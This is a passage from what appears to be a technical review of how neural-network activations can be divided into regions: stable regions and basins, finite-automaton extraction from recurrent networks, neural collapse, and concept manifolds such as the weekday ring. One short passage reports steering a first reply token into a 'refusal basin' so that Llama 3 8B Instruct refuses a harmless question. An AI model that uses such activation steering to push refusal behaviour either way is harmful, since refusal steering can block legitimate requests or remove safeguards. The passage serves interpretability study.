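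They also list other explanations. Plateaus might reflect general robustness learned in training and have nothing to do with correcting interference. Or real activations might lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and the model might move stray points back onto it. The model would then correct errors without treating fixed directions as features. The higher $p$ would still show that the model treats certain directions differently, but it would not explain why.

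A high $p$ isn't enough to identify a concept either. In preliminary experiments, searching for the directions with the highest $p$ turned up directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Real and synthetic activations

If models process real activations differently from other points, synthetic activations should behave differently even when they resemble real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations by adding up SAE features. Their most careful version matched how often the features are active and the angles between them. When they moved a real activation towards one of these, the output jumped after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 towards another real activation and 52 towards a random point. But the plateaus around the synthetic activations were much weaker than those around real ones, and about as weak as those around random points. A list of SAE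 features with plausible strengths and angles therefore leaves out something that affects the model's output.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They made three kinds of synthetic activation:

- Norm-matched activations have random directions but realistic lengths.
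- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different real activation.
- Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

One test measured how much an activation's length grows as it passes through a layer. Real activations generally grew moderately, while synthetic ones shrank in many layers. In each model's best layer, a simple threshold on growth separated real from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. In the last layers tested, the figures were only 0.555, 0.742 and 0.478, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

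As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real ones. This fits the idea that the model corrects unnatural activations, but similar growth doesn't prove that an activation has come to represent anything sensible.

In another test, similar to the interpolation between prompts, the researchers drew a circle around the origin through two activations, so every point on it has the same length. They passed the points through several layers and measured the speed, which is how far the output moves for a small change in angle. Low speed corresponds to a plateau and high speed to a boundary. They call the low-speed areas basins because they think the layers draw nearby activations together there.

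Speed usually peaked between two real activations, while two synthetic Gaussian activations generally shared one basin. Peak height separated real pairs from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.963 in Llama, 0.984 in OLMo and 0.938 in Qwen. Gaussian activations have the same overall spread and correlations as real ones, so these properties alone can't explain the boundaries. A single layer showed no such difference in speed, which agrees with Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that boundaries build up gradually.

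### Steering between basins

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for basins with a recognisable meaning. They averaged Llama's activations for Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek and examined the directions between the three averages. Along these directions, each language's activations fell in their own basin, and the English basin was the largest.

They used the basins to make the model switch from English to Chinese. Their adaptive method adjusts the strength of the added vector for each activation, so that the activation lands at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin, instead of adding the same vector everywhere. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese and how often it belonged to another language, on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to any language.

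| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Other language, Wikipedia | Other language, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method beats a tuned fixed strength by only about one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on other text, and it remains ten points below the best possible result on Wikipedia. The experiment shows that the basins contain useful information about how far to steer. It is weaker evidence that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another, since a fixed strength that ignores the basins works almost as well.

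In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers found two basins along the direction that separates refusing a request from complying with it. When they moved only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?". They don't report how often this works.

### No list of regions

Stable regions are closer to being homogeneous in effect than the other regions discussed so far. In a given context, swapping one activation for another in the same stable region barely changes the output, whereas a swap within a cluster or polytope may change it more.

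Nobody has a practical way to list the stable regions of a model. Comparing every pair among just 1,000 activations, with 50 steps per pair, would take almost 25 million runs through the later layers. Even then, the results wouldn't determine the regions, because a jump between $A$ and $B$ shows only that the straight line between them crosses a boundary. A curved path might connect them without crossing one. The boundaries may also move when the earlier tokens change, because $F$ depends on the rest of the prompt.

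The method doesn't name the regions either. Finlayson and colleagues could identify a Chinese basin because they started with Chinese documents, and they leave finding basins without such data to future work. One could use k-means or Exemplar Partitioning to find candidate regions, then measure how the output changes along paths within and between a sample of them. If the output stayed nearly constant within clusters and jumped between them, the activations in each cluster would have similar effects as well as similar values. Each cluster would also come with example texts to help name it.

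## Turning the states of a recurrent network into a finite automaton

Stable regions are hard to list partly because a language model's output changes by degrees. An older line of research studies networks that only accept or reject strings of symbols, where it is easier to decide whether two activations are equivalent. It began around 1990 with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. At each step, the network computes a new activation, its state vector $h_t$, from the previous one and the next symbol $x_t$:

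$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t) .$$

After the last symbol, an output function turns the state vector into "accept" or "reject". Suppose the state vectors fall into a few regions, and each symbol always leads from a given region to the same next region. Then the region alone determines everything that follows, and a researcher can rewrite the network as a finite automaton.

### Automata and their states

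A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. This one accepts strings with an even number of 1s:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | accept |
| Odd | Odd | Even | reject |

For the string 1101, the automaton moves from "even" to "odd", "even", "even" and "odd", so it rejects the string.

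In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen stresses the standard definition of a state, by which two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Applied to a region of state vectors, this definition is an exact form of homogeneity in effect. It is hard to satisfy, since two vectors that give the same output now may give different outputs three symbols later.

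### Cutting each neuron's range into intervals

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose neurons have values between 0 and 1. Their method is:

1. Divide each neuron's range into $q$ equal intervals. With $N$ neurons, this gives $q^N$ regions.
2. Start from the network's initial state vector, and make its region the start state.
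3. Feed in each possible symbol and record which region the new vector falls in. A region reached for the first time becomes a new state.
4. Continue from each new region, always using the first vector that reached it, until no new regions appear.
5. Merge states that give the same answers for every continuation.

A region is an accepting state if one neuron, the response neuron, is above 0.5. In an example with two neurons and $q = 3$, the search reached six of the nine regions. The resulting automaton accepted exactly the strings without three 0s in a row, for which four states are enough.

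Different values of $q$ can give different automata. Omlin and Giles recommend increasing $q$ from 2 and keeping the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. They tested this rule on networks with eight neurons that had learned from strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton, with 25 networks for each size of training set. The table shows the average error on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000:

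| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The smallest automaton was usually the best, and it made far fewer errors than the network it came from. This helps if the goal is to learn the language, but it also means that the automaton doesn't describe the network accurately. Small deviations in the network's state vector can build up over a long string, whereas the automaton in effect resets the vector to the region's first member after every symbol.

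### One region, two states

The first vector to reach a region may be a poor representative, as it may be in Exemplar Partitioning. Take a network with a single neuron that accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. Its state has three possible values, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged:

| Number of 1s so far | State | Region if $q=2$ | Region if $q=3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
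| Multiple of three | 0.9 | upper | upper | accept |
| One more | 0.1 | lower | lower | reject |
| Two more | 0.4 | lower | middle | reject |

With $q = 2$, the strings 1 and 11 land in the same region, which looks homogeneous because the network rejects both. But adding another 1 turns them into 11, which the network should reject, and 111, which it should accept. The method follows only the vector 0.1, which leads to 0.4, still in the lower region. It therefore produces an automaton that never leaves the lower region and accepts only strings without 1s.

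If 111 is among the training strings, Omlin and Giles's rule rejects this automaton and increases $q$ to 3, which works. But increasing $q$ divides every neuron's range more finely, including parts that caused no problem. With 50 neurons, even $q = 2$ gives about $10^{15}$ regions.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued that a finite automaton may be the wrong description however finely one cuts. In some systems, nearby states move apart exponentially while staying within a bounded area. One of his examples is a single number $x$ that changes to $2x$ at each step, dropping the whole-number part. The output is A if $x$ is in the lowest third of the range from 0 to 1, B in the middle third and C in the highest. Starting from 0.20 and 0.21, we get:

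| Step | From 0.20 | From 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, A | 0.21, A |
| 1 | 0.40, B | 0.42, B |
| 2 | 0.80, C | 0.84, C |
| 3 | 0.60, B | 0.68, C |

The gap doubles at each step, so a finer partition only delays when states in the same region give different outputs. Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three state units. A thousand points that started within a ball of radius 0.01 lay on both sides of the output boundary after seven steps, and spread through most of the available space within fifty. A researcher who extracts an automaton from such a network will see one region lead to several others, as if the transitions were random.

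He also argues that the complexity comes partly from the observer's choice of regions. Suppose an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of nearly equal length. Over wheels of all speeds, these pairs of runs form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognize because the runs can be arbitrarily long. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, which is a more complex class, even though the wheels are the same.

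The wheel is the weaker example, because a single wheel produces at most three different pairs of runs, so the complexity also depends on pooling wheels of different speeds. Both examples run without input, whereas a network trained to recognise a language has to give the right answer for every string. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites Casey's 1996 proof that this requirement can be enough to rule out Kolen's scenario. If a recurrent network robustly learns a regular language, meaning one that some finite automaton recognises, its state space must be organised to match that automaton.

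A researcher may not know whether the network has learned a regular language. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. A finite automaton can at best approximate these networks. Kolen accepted that this doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the automaton and will throw the network away.

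### Splitting a region when a counterexample requires it

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) start with a single region and split it only when they can prove that it mixes two states. They use L\*, Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from two kinds of query. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which the network's output answers directly. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it is not, the answer must include a string that it gets wrong.

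To answer the second kind of query, the method builds another automaton from the current regions, much as Omlin and Giles do, and follows the same strings through both. Two conflicts can occur:

- The network and the proposed automaton disagree about a string. This string is a counterexample and goes back to L\*.
- Strings that reach the same region lead to different states of the proposed automaton. The method finds an ending that separates these states, adds it to each string, and runs the results through the network. If the network disagrees with the proposal, L\* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the region is mixed, and the method splits it.

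The new boundary comes from a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin. Each such split adds only one region.

In the multiple-of-three example, suppose L\* has proposed the correct three-state automaton, but the network's states are still divided only at 0.5. The strings 1 and 11 share the lower region but lead to different states of the automaton. Appending a 1 to each gives 11, which the network rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The lower region therefore contains network states that behave differently, so the method splits it between 0.1 and 0.4.

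The proof is possible because the network's answers are exact. One differing answer proves that two state vectors aren't equivalent, and the same pair shows where to split. In a language model, a researcher would first have to choose a threshold, as with stable regions.

The test can prove that a region is mixed, but not that it is homogeneous. In our example, L\* first proposes the two-state automaton that accepts only strings without 1s. The two regions give the same automaton, so the procedure finds no conflict and stops with the wrong answer. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, and reduce the risk by supplying one accepted and one rejected string and by making the first split produce many regions. In one of their 54 main experiments on random languages, the method still returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

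### What the refined regions recovered

In those 54 experiments, the networks had learned languages defined by small random automata, and the method recovered the exact language in 36. It also recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple languages over 0 and 1, in under two seconds each. For ten-state automata over three letters, the extracted automata agreed with GRU networks on about 99.9% of strings of length 1,000.

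Equal intervals did much worse on these ten-state languages. With $q = 2$, Weiss and colleagues couldn't extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states. The partial automata were often over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but perhaps only because nearly every state vector was alone in its region.

A harder test used strings of letters with balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can recognise this language at every depth of nesting, but one can do so up to a fixed depth. The refined regions gave automata that were correct to depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When L\* got its counterexamples from random strings instead, it reached only depth 2 or 3. K-means with up to 100 clusters gave automata that nearly worked to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

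The search also exposed errors in networks that looked perfect. One network classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method found within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method could not find a good automaton for this network. After about three minutes, L\* had proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The method is therefore more reliable for finding mistakes than for extracting an accurate automaton from a network that makes many of them.

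Later methods repair regions in other ways. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) joins state vectors within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one another and merges the resulting groups. If this leads to an inconsistency, it halves $\varepsilon$ and starts again. The final automaton reproduces the recorded runs but does not define transitions that never occurred in them. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) builds a tree from recorded runs, then merges states that are similar enough.

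### How the regions form

A network's states can gather into a few regions as it learns. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extracted automata throughout the training of a 100-unit network on the even-or-odd task. They treated each string's state vector as a separate state unless it coincided with another. The network first built a complete tree, with a different state for each training string, as if it were memorising them. Then states merged until only finitely many remained, and the network's error fell at all string lengths together. Although trained on strings of up to ten symbols, the network could then handle strings of 10,000.

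Their explanation relies on continuity. If two strings should lead to the same future outputs, moving one state vector closer to the other also moves its outputs closer to the correct ones, so training can pull the two vectors together. All 103,460 pairs that merged did agree on every future output.

Many pairs that could have merged did not, especially those involving short strings. The final automaton was equivalent to the one in our first table but had far more than two states. A single state of the minimal automaton can thus correspond to several separate regions of activation space. In such a network, the activations within each cluster have similar values and effects, but we can't tell from distance alone that two clusters have the same role.

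### Transformers and state-space models

If two strings leave a recurrent network in the same state, the network will produce the same outputs for any symbols that follow. A transformer also attends to the earlier symbols, so two strings with the same activation at the last position may still lead to different outputs when the same symbols follow. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore describes the state transitions it extracts as a simulation rather than a true picture of how transformers work.

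In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied Weiss and colleagues' method to small transformers, dividing the activations just before the output step. A Moore machine is an automaton that can give more than two answers. For six simple languages, they recovered the right machine in 17 of 18 runs. The transformers did not learn to tell odd from even numbers of 1s in strings longer than the training strings, and there the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time.

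A transformer can get something like a recurrent state by writing down its intermediate results. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to track the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects and to write it out after each step. The combined effect has 60 possible values, and they could match 90% of the neurons in the last layer's MLP block to a particular value. This is some evidence of an automaton, but the model has to output the value as its next token, so neurons near the output would probably specialise this way in any model that gets the answers right.

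State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a state vector from one symbol to the next. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) proves that some of these models can represent any Moore machine exactly, but reports that ordinary training fails to find such a structure even when it would solve the task. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) finds that Mamba has difficulty tracking some automata. A trained model therefore may not contain an automaton to extract, even if its architecture can represent one.

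*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars for nested structures, such as brackets, without dividing activations into regions. It uses only a model's yes-or-no answers, so it also works for transformers, but it describes the model's behaviour and not its activations.

Kolen's worry about automata that come from the observer also arises in recent work on transformers. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, each of which emits symbols at random. He divided the activations into four regions with k-means, matched the regions to the hidden states using labels, and compared the transitions between regions with the true ones. In the next table, lower transition errors are better. The last column shows how much more the output changed when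 he swapped in an activation from a different region than when he swapped in one from the same region.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, shuffled labels | Extra effect of a different region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

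When the symbols reveal the state clearly, an untrained transformer gives nearly the same transitions as a trained one, so the regions reflect the input more than what the model has learned. When the symbols barely reveal the state, k-means still returns four regions, but their transitions are no better than those from shuffled labels. The best possible predictor of such a process tracks a probability for each hidden state, so its internal state can vary continuously even though the process has only four states.

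## Whether activations form separate clusters or continuous shapes

K-means returns as many regions as the researcher asks for, whether or not there are gaps between the activations. If there are gaps, the boundaries can run through empty space, and a slightly different method will group most activations the same way. If the activations form a continuous curve or surface, any boundary across it separates some points that are almost identical.

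### Neural collapse

Image classifiers provide the clearest case of separate clusters. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after they already classified almost every training image correctly. They used three architectures and seven datasets, and followed the activations that the final linear classifier reads. As training continued, four things happened:

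- The activations of each class shrank towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle approached $-1/(C-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of about 96°.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lined up with the class mean.
- The classifier's decisions became the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

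The network's own classes then form a Voronoi partition. For the training images, activations in the same region have nearly the same value, meaning and effect. Few other regions in this reference are this uniform in all three.

New images behave differently. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse by the ratio

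$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert h-\mu_{c}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert \mu_{c}-\mu\rVert^2} ,$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\mu_c$ is the mean of its class and $\mu$ is the mean of the class means. In a ResNet18 trained on small photographs, the ratio collapsed for training images but not for test images. Full collapse on new images would be too good to be true, since a network trained on only ten images would have to send every new image to the point for its correct class. Hui and colleagues also found that VGG networks kept some spread on two datasets, and that more collapse could make the activations less useful for a new task.

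Even on training images, practical networks usually don't collapse exactly. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, attribute this partly to the later layers' limited ability to rearrange the activations they receive from earlier layers, which are far from collapsed. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the spread within classes falls steadily through the shallower layers and then levels off. Collapse also takes longer than ordinary training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of it within the usual number of steps for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets or BERT on two text datasets.

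### Language models

A language model's classes are the tokens it has to predict, and several different tokens can often follow the same context. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped late-layer activations by the token that came next in the text, then used k-means to group those tokens into ten categories. In 13 of 14 models, differences between activations with the same next token accounted for 79–91% of the variance. Differences between tokens in the same category accounted for 4–13%, and differences between categories for 4–12%. In the remaining model, GPT-2 XL, differences between activations with the same next token accounted for 69%.

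Abrahao argues that the spread of activations within a category is necessary. If the choice between two tokens of the same category depends on the context, the activations must differ enough across contexts for the output step to make that choice. He proves a lower bound on the spread for a binary version of the problem. On this view, more training won't remove the spread.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examined hundreds of language models and reported that properties of neural collapse emerge as models get larger and train for longer, but Abrahao found no consistent relation to size. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, since an earlier version of Abrahao's paper reported a strong trend with size that turned out to come from the measure.

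A large spread within classes doesn't rule out gaps between them. Suppose two equally common classes vary in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, and their means are 20 apart. The difference between the classes accounts for only 100 of the total variance of 1,100, or 9%. But along the line between the means, the classes are centred 20 within-class standard deviations apart. The squared distance between two activations averages 2,000 within a class and 2,400 across classes, and with so many dimensions it is usually close to these averages. Almost every activation's nearest neighbours therefore belong to its own class.

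Nearest neighbours can thus reveal clusters that don't show up in shares of variance. Osman and colleagues used them to test whether activations for the same noun stay together. They took 10,000 passages ending in a noun and varied the number of different nouns. With $m$ passages per noun, they measured the fraction of each activation's $m-1$ nearest neighbours that came from passages ending in the same noun. In Qwen3-8B, this fraction was close to 1 in the early and middle layers for every number of nouns, but it fell in the last layers, to around 0.2–0.4 for the sets with the most nouns. Without clustering it would be about $1/n$ for $n$ nouns, so 0.2 with 2,500 nouns is still 500 times the chance level.

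They confirmed the clusters with a second test, which compares the distances to the $k/2$-th and $k$-th nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the activations vary in. If each noun has its own cluster, the estimate should change once $k$ reaches $m$, because the $k$-th neighbour then has to come from another cluster. The estimate changed as expected for all six values of $k$ they tried, from 16 to 512.

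These clusters depend on the current token, whereas Abrahao grouped activations by the next one. The late layers have to predict the next token, which may be why activations for different words mix there. Where the clusters are clear, a researcher also learns little from them, since the current token is already visible in the text.

### Concepts on rings and curves

Many concepts vary by degrees or have a natural order, so separate clusters don't seem to suit them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) looked for such concepts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It grouped SAE features with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the activations rebuilt from three of the 1,000 groups formed circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century,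 each in the right order.

A circle in two dimensions could be a by-product of two simpler features, and two tests check for this. If the features were independent, like latitude and longitude, some rotation of the axes would make one coordinate uninformative about the other. If they never occurred together, many points would lie in a narrow band where one of them is zero. The three circles ranked among the top 28 groups on a measure that combines both tests. However, neither test requires a continuous circle, so seven separate points at the corners of a heptagon can also score well.

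Engels and colleagues then showed that the circles affect a model's answers. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers set the two circle coordinates to those of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

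In most of their plots, nothing lay between neighbouring days. But in layer 30 of Mistral, adding "very early" before a day moved its activation towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory that covers both cases. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. Their first hypothesis is that values and representations correspond one to one and continuously. If so, a concept whose values form an interval appears as a curve, a circle of values appears as a loop, and seven separate values appear as seven separate points. Under this theory, whether weekdays form a continuous ring depends on which values the concept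 has in the model.

Their second hypothesis is that cosine similarity between nearby representations falls as the distance between the concept values they represent grows. If so, the length of a path along the manifold is proportional to the distance it covers between concept values.

To measure such paths, they linked each representation to its $K$ nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links. For years in GPT-2 Small, the order along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances matched the gaps between calendar years poorly, because recent years were further apart on the curve. They fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers replaced each year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step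 from 1900 to 1901. The better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the researchers chose the new scale after the first one had failed.

The method also can't detect gaps, because $K$ was raised until all the points were connected, which would link even two well-separated clusters.

A better case for continuous representations comes from models trained on a process whose mathematics is known. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used a process with hidden states, like the one in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to these hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The belief states that can occur form a fractal.

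A linear projection of the transformer's activations closely resembled this fractal. A partition into three regions, one per hidden state, would record only which state is most likely, so it would not distinguish an observer who is 40% sure of that state from one who is 99% sure. The result is good evidence that a transformer can represent graded probabilities, although a small model trained on an artificial process may not be typical of large language models.

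### What cutting a ring into cells loses

Suppose activations really do fill a ring evenly. If we cut it into $K$ equal arcs and replace every point with the centroid of its arc, the share of the variance we lose is

$$1-\left(\frac{\sin(\pi/K)}{\pi/K}\right)^2 .$$

If points spread evenly around a ring are divided into equal arcs and each point is replaced by the mean of its arc, the share of variance lost is 32% for three arcs, 6.5% for seven and 0.6% for 24. A few k-means clusters can therefore preserve most of the ring's variance.

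Dividing the ring into cells also loses other information, however small this error is. With seven arcs, two points one degree apart on either side of a boundary have centroids 51° apart. The cells' labels don't show which cells are neighbours, although a researcher can work this out from the centroids. Simple rules also become lookup tables. On the ring, "three days later" is a rotation by 154° from any starting day, but with seven unordered cells, adding between one and seven days requires a table with 49 entries.

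If the activations occupy only seven points, one for each day, dividing them into seven cells preserves all their positions. So it matters whether any activations lie between the days.

### The weekday ring between the days

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day over many sentences and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids. If $c_s$ is the centroid of the day in the sentence, steering an activation $a$ to position $u$ on the curve $\sigma$ gives

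$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s .$$

They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the weekday in layer 2, and recorded the effect at the final full stop. As they moved the activation round the ring in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, as it does at the boundaries of stable regions.

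To check more than one path, they measured sensitivity, the size of the response in layer 28 to a very small change in layer 2, over a disc that contained the ring. It had seven minima, one at each day. These extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title. The next table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between days than at them:

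| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the weekday subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The result is strong along the ring in Llama and Mistral, but the overall difference is only 12% in Llama and almost zero in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces such activations. They acknowledge that nobody has established how reliable this sign is, and 12% is weak evidence that the space between the days is unnatural.

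The steps might also come from the output vocabulary, which has a token for each day but none for the time between two days. Gupta and colleagues chose sentences in which weekdays had only 2% of the next-token probability, but steering still changed the weekday tokens' scores a lot. They then removed all 14 weekday tokens (each day with and without a leading space) from the output. This made the response much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern, so the weekday tokens amplify it but are not its only cause.

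The choice of layer made a large difference to the results. When Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered around the ring in layer 28, just before the model answered a weekday question, the answers changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but steered at the weekday itself in layer 2, and the answers changed in steps. A change in layer 28 passes through few later layers, so the output follows it fairly directly, and a smooth response there doesn't show that earlier layers process the ring as continuous. Similarly, the steps reflect how later layers process an activation and don't show that the activations themselves have gaps.

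### What might fill the gaps

Gupta and colleagues therefore also looked for inputs whose activations would lie between the days. They first varied the time of day in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 different hours. If the ring represented continuous time, late evening should lie nearly halfway to the next day. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, so the shift should be more than 20°, but the largest they found was 6.3°.

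The shifts went in the expected direction, as Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The plane of the ring contained only 0.2% of the variation with the hour, so the model represents the time of day almost entirely in other directions.

A steering experiment supports this. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Moving it equally far along the difference between "late" and "early", after removing the part of that difference that lies along the ring, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

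The second candidate was uncertainty about the day. In "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the model might place the activation between Monday and Tuesday. The researchers varied the confidence in five steps, from "always" to "never", for all 21 pairs of days. As the two days became equally likely, the activations stayed near one of the two spokes and moved towards the centre, by 21–27% on average. Once the other day was more likely, most activations lay near its spoke and moved outwards again as confidence increased.

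This was clear for days two or three apart, and five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern. For adjacent days, the two spokes were too close together to separate cleanly. Those pairs are the most relevant to whether activations fill the arcs between neighbouring days, so the experiment doesn't rule out some intermediate activations there. The angle seems to be discrete, but the distance from the centre varies with confidence, so each day's activations spread along a spoke, and a region for Monday would need its own direction of variation.

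Finally, they examined almost 33,000 16-token excerpts of ordinary web text, each ending in a weekday. Here the days did not form obvious clusters in the plane of the ring. Activations for the same day were typically spread over 0.65 ring radii, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the mean of the seven resulting activations. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and seven clear clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together rather than rotating them around the ring. This supports the view that the arcs have no meaning of their own, but a clustering algorithm doesn't have the other six versions of each excerpt, so it can't subtract that mean. On that plane, k-means would be grouping points still spread out by context, even though a linear classifier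 can identify the day almost perfectly from the full activation.

The tests are good evidence that the space between weekdays represents neither time nor uncertainty in Llama, but they don't settle whether other manifolds are continuous. Texts never mention a day between Monday and Tuesday, so learning to represent one would be of little use to a model. Temperatures, ages and colours have intermediate values, and texts mention many of them. Gupta and colleagues say that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, and they leave concepts such as colour to future work.

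### Sparse autoencoders on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what happens when an SAE has to describe a continuous shape. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and their strengths give the position. Two features, one per axis, could do this for a circle if an SAE allowed negative strengths.
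- In shattering, each feature covers its own part of the manifold, so the SAE has in effect cut it into cells.
- In dilution, many features with overlapping parts are active at once, and no small group describes the whole.

In the first experiment, SAEs were trained on artificial data made by adding up points from circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they used about four features per point. The shapes shattered when the SAEs used fewer features and became diluted when they used more.

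In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, five types of sparse autoencoder mostly produced dilution, meaning that they used far more features to describe a manifold than it had dimensions. When the manifold represented calendar years, some features responded to years with the same final digit, while others indicated the decade. When it represented days of the week, individual features responded mainly to individual days.

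Such features may come from how the SAE divides the activations, so they are not evidence that the model has seven separate states. An SAE can split even a continuous circle into separate features, as it did with the artificial data.

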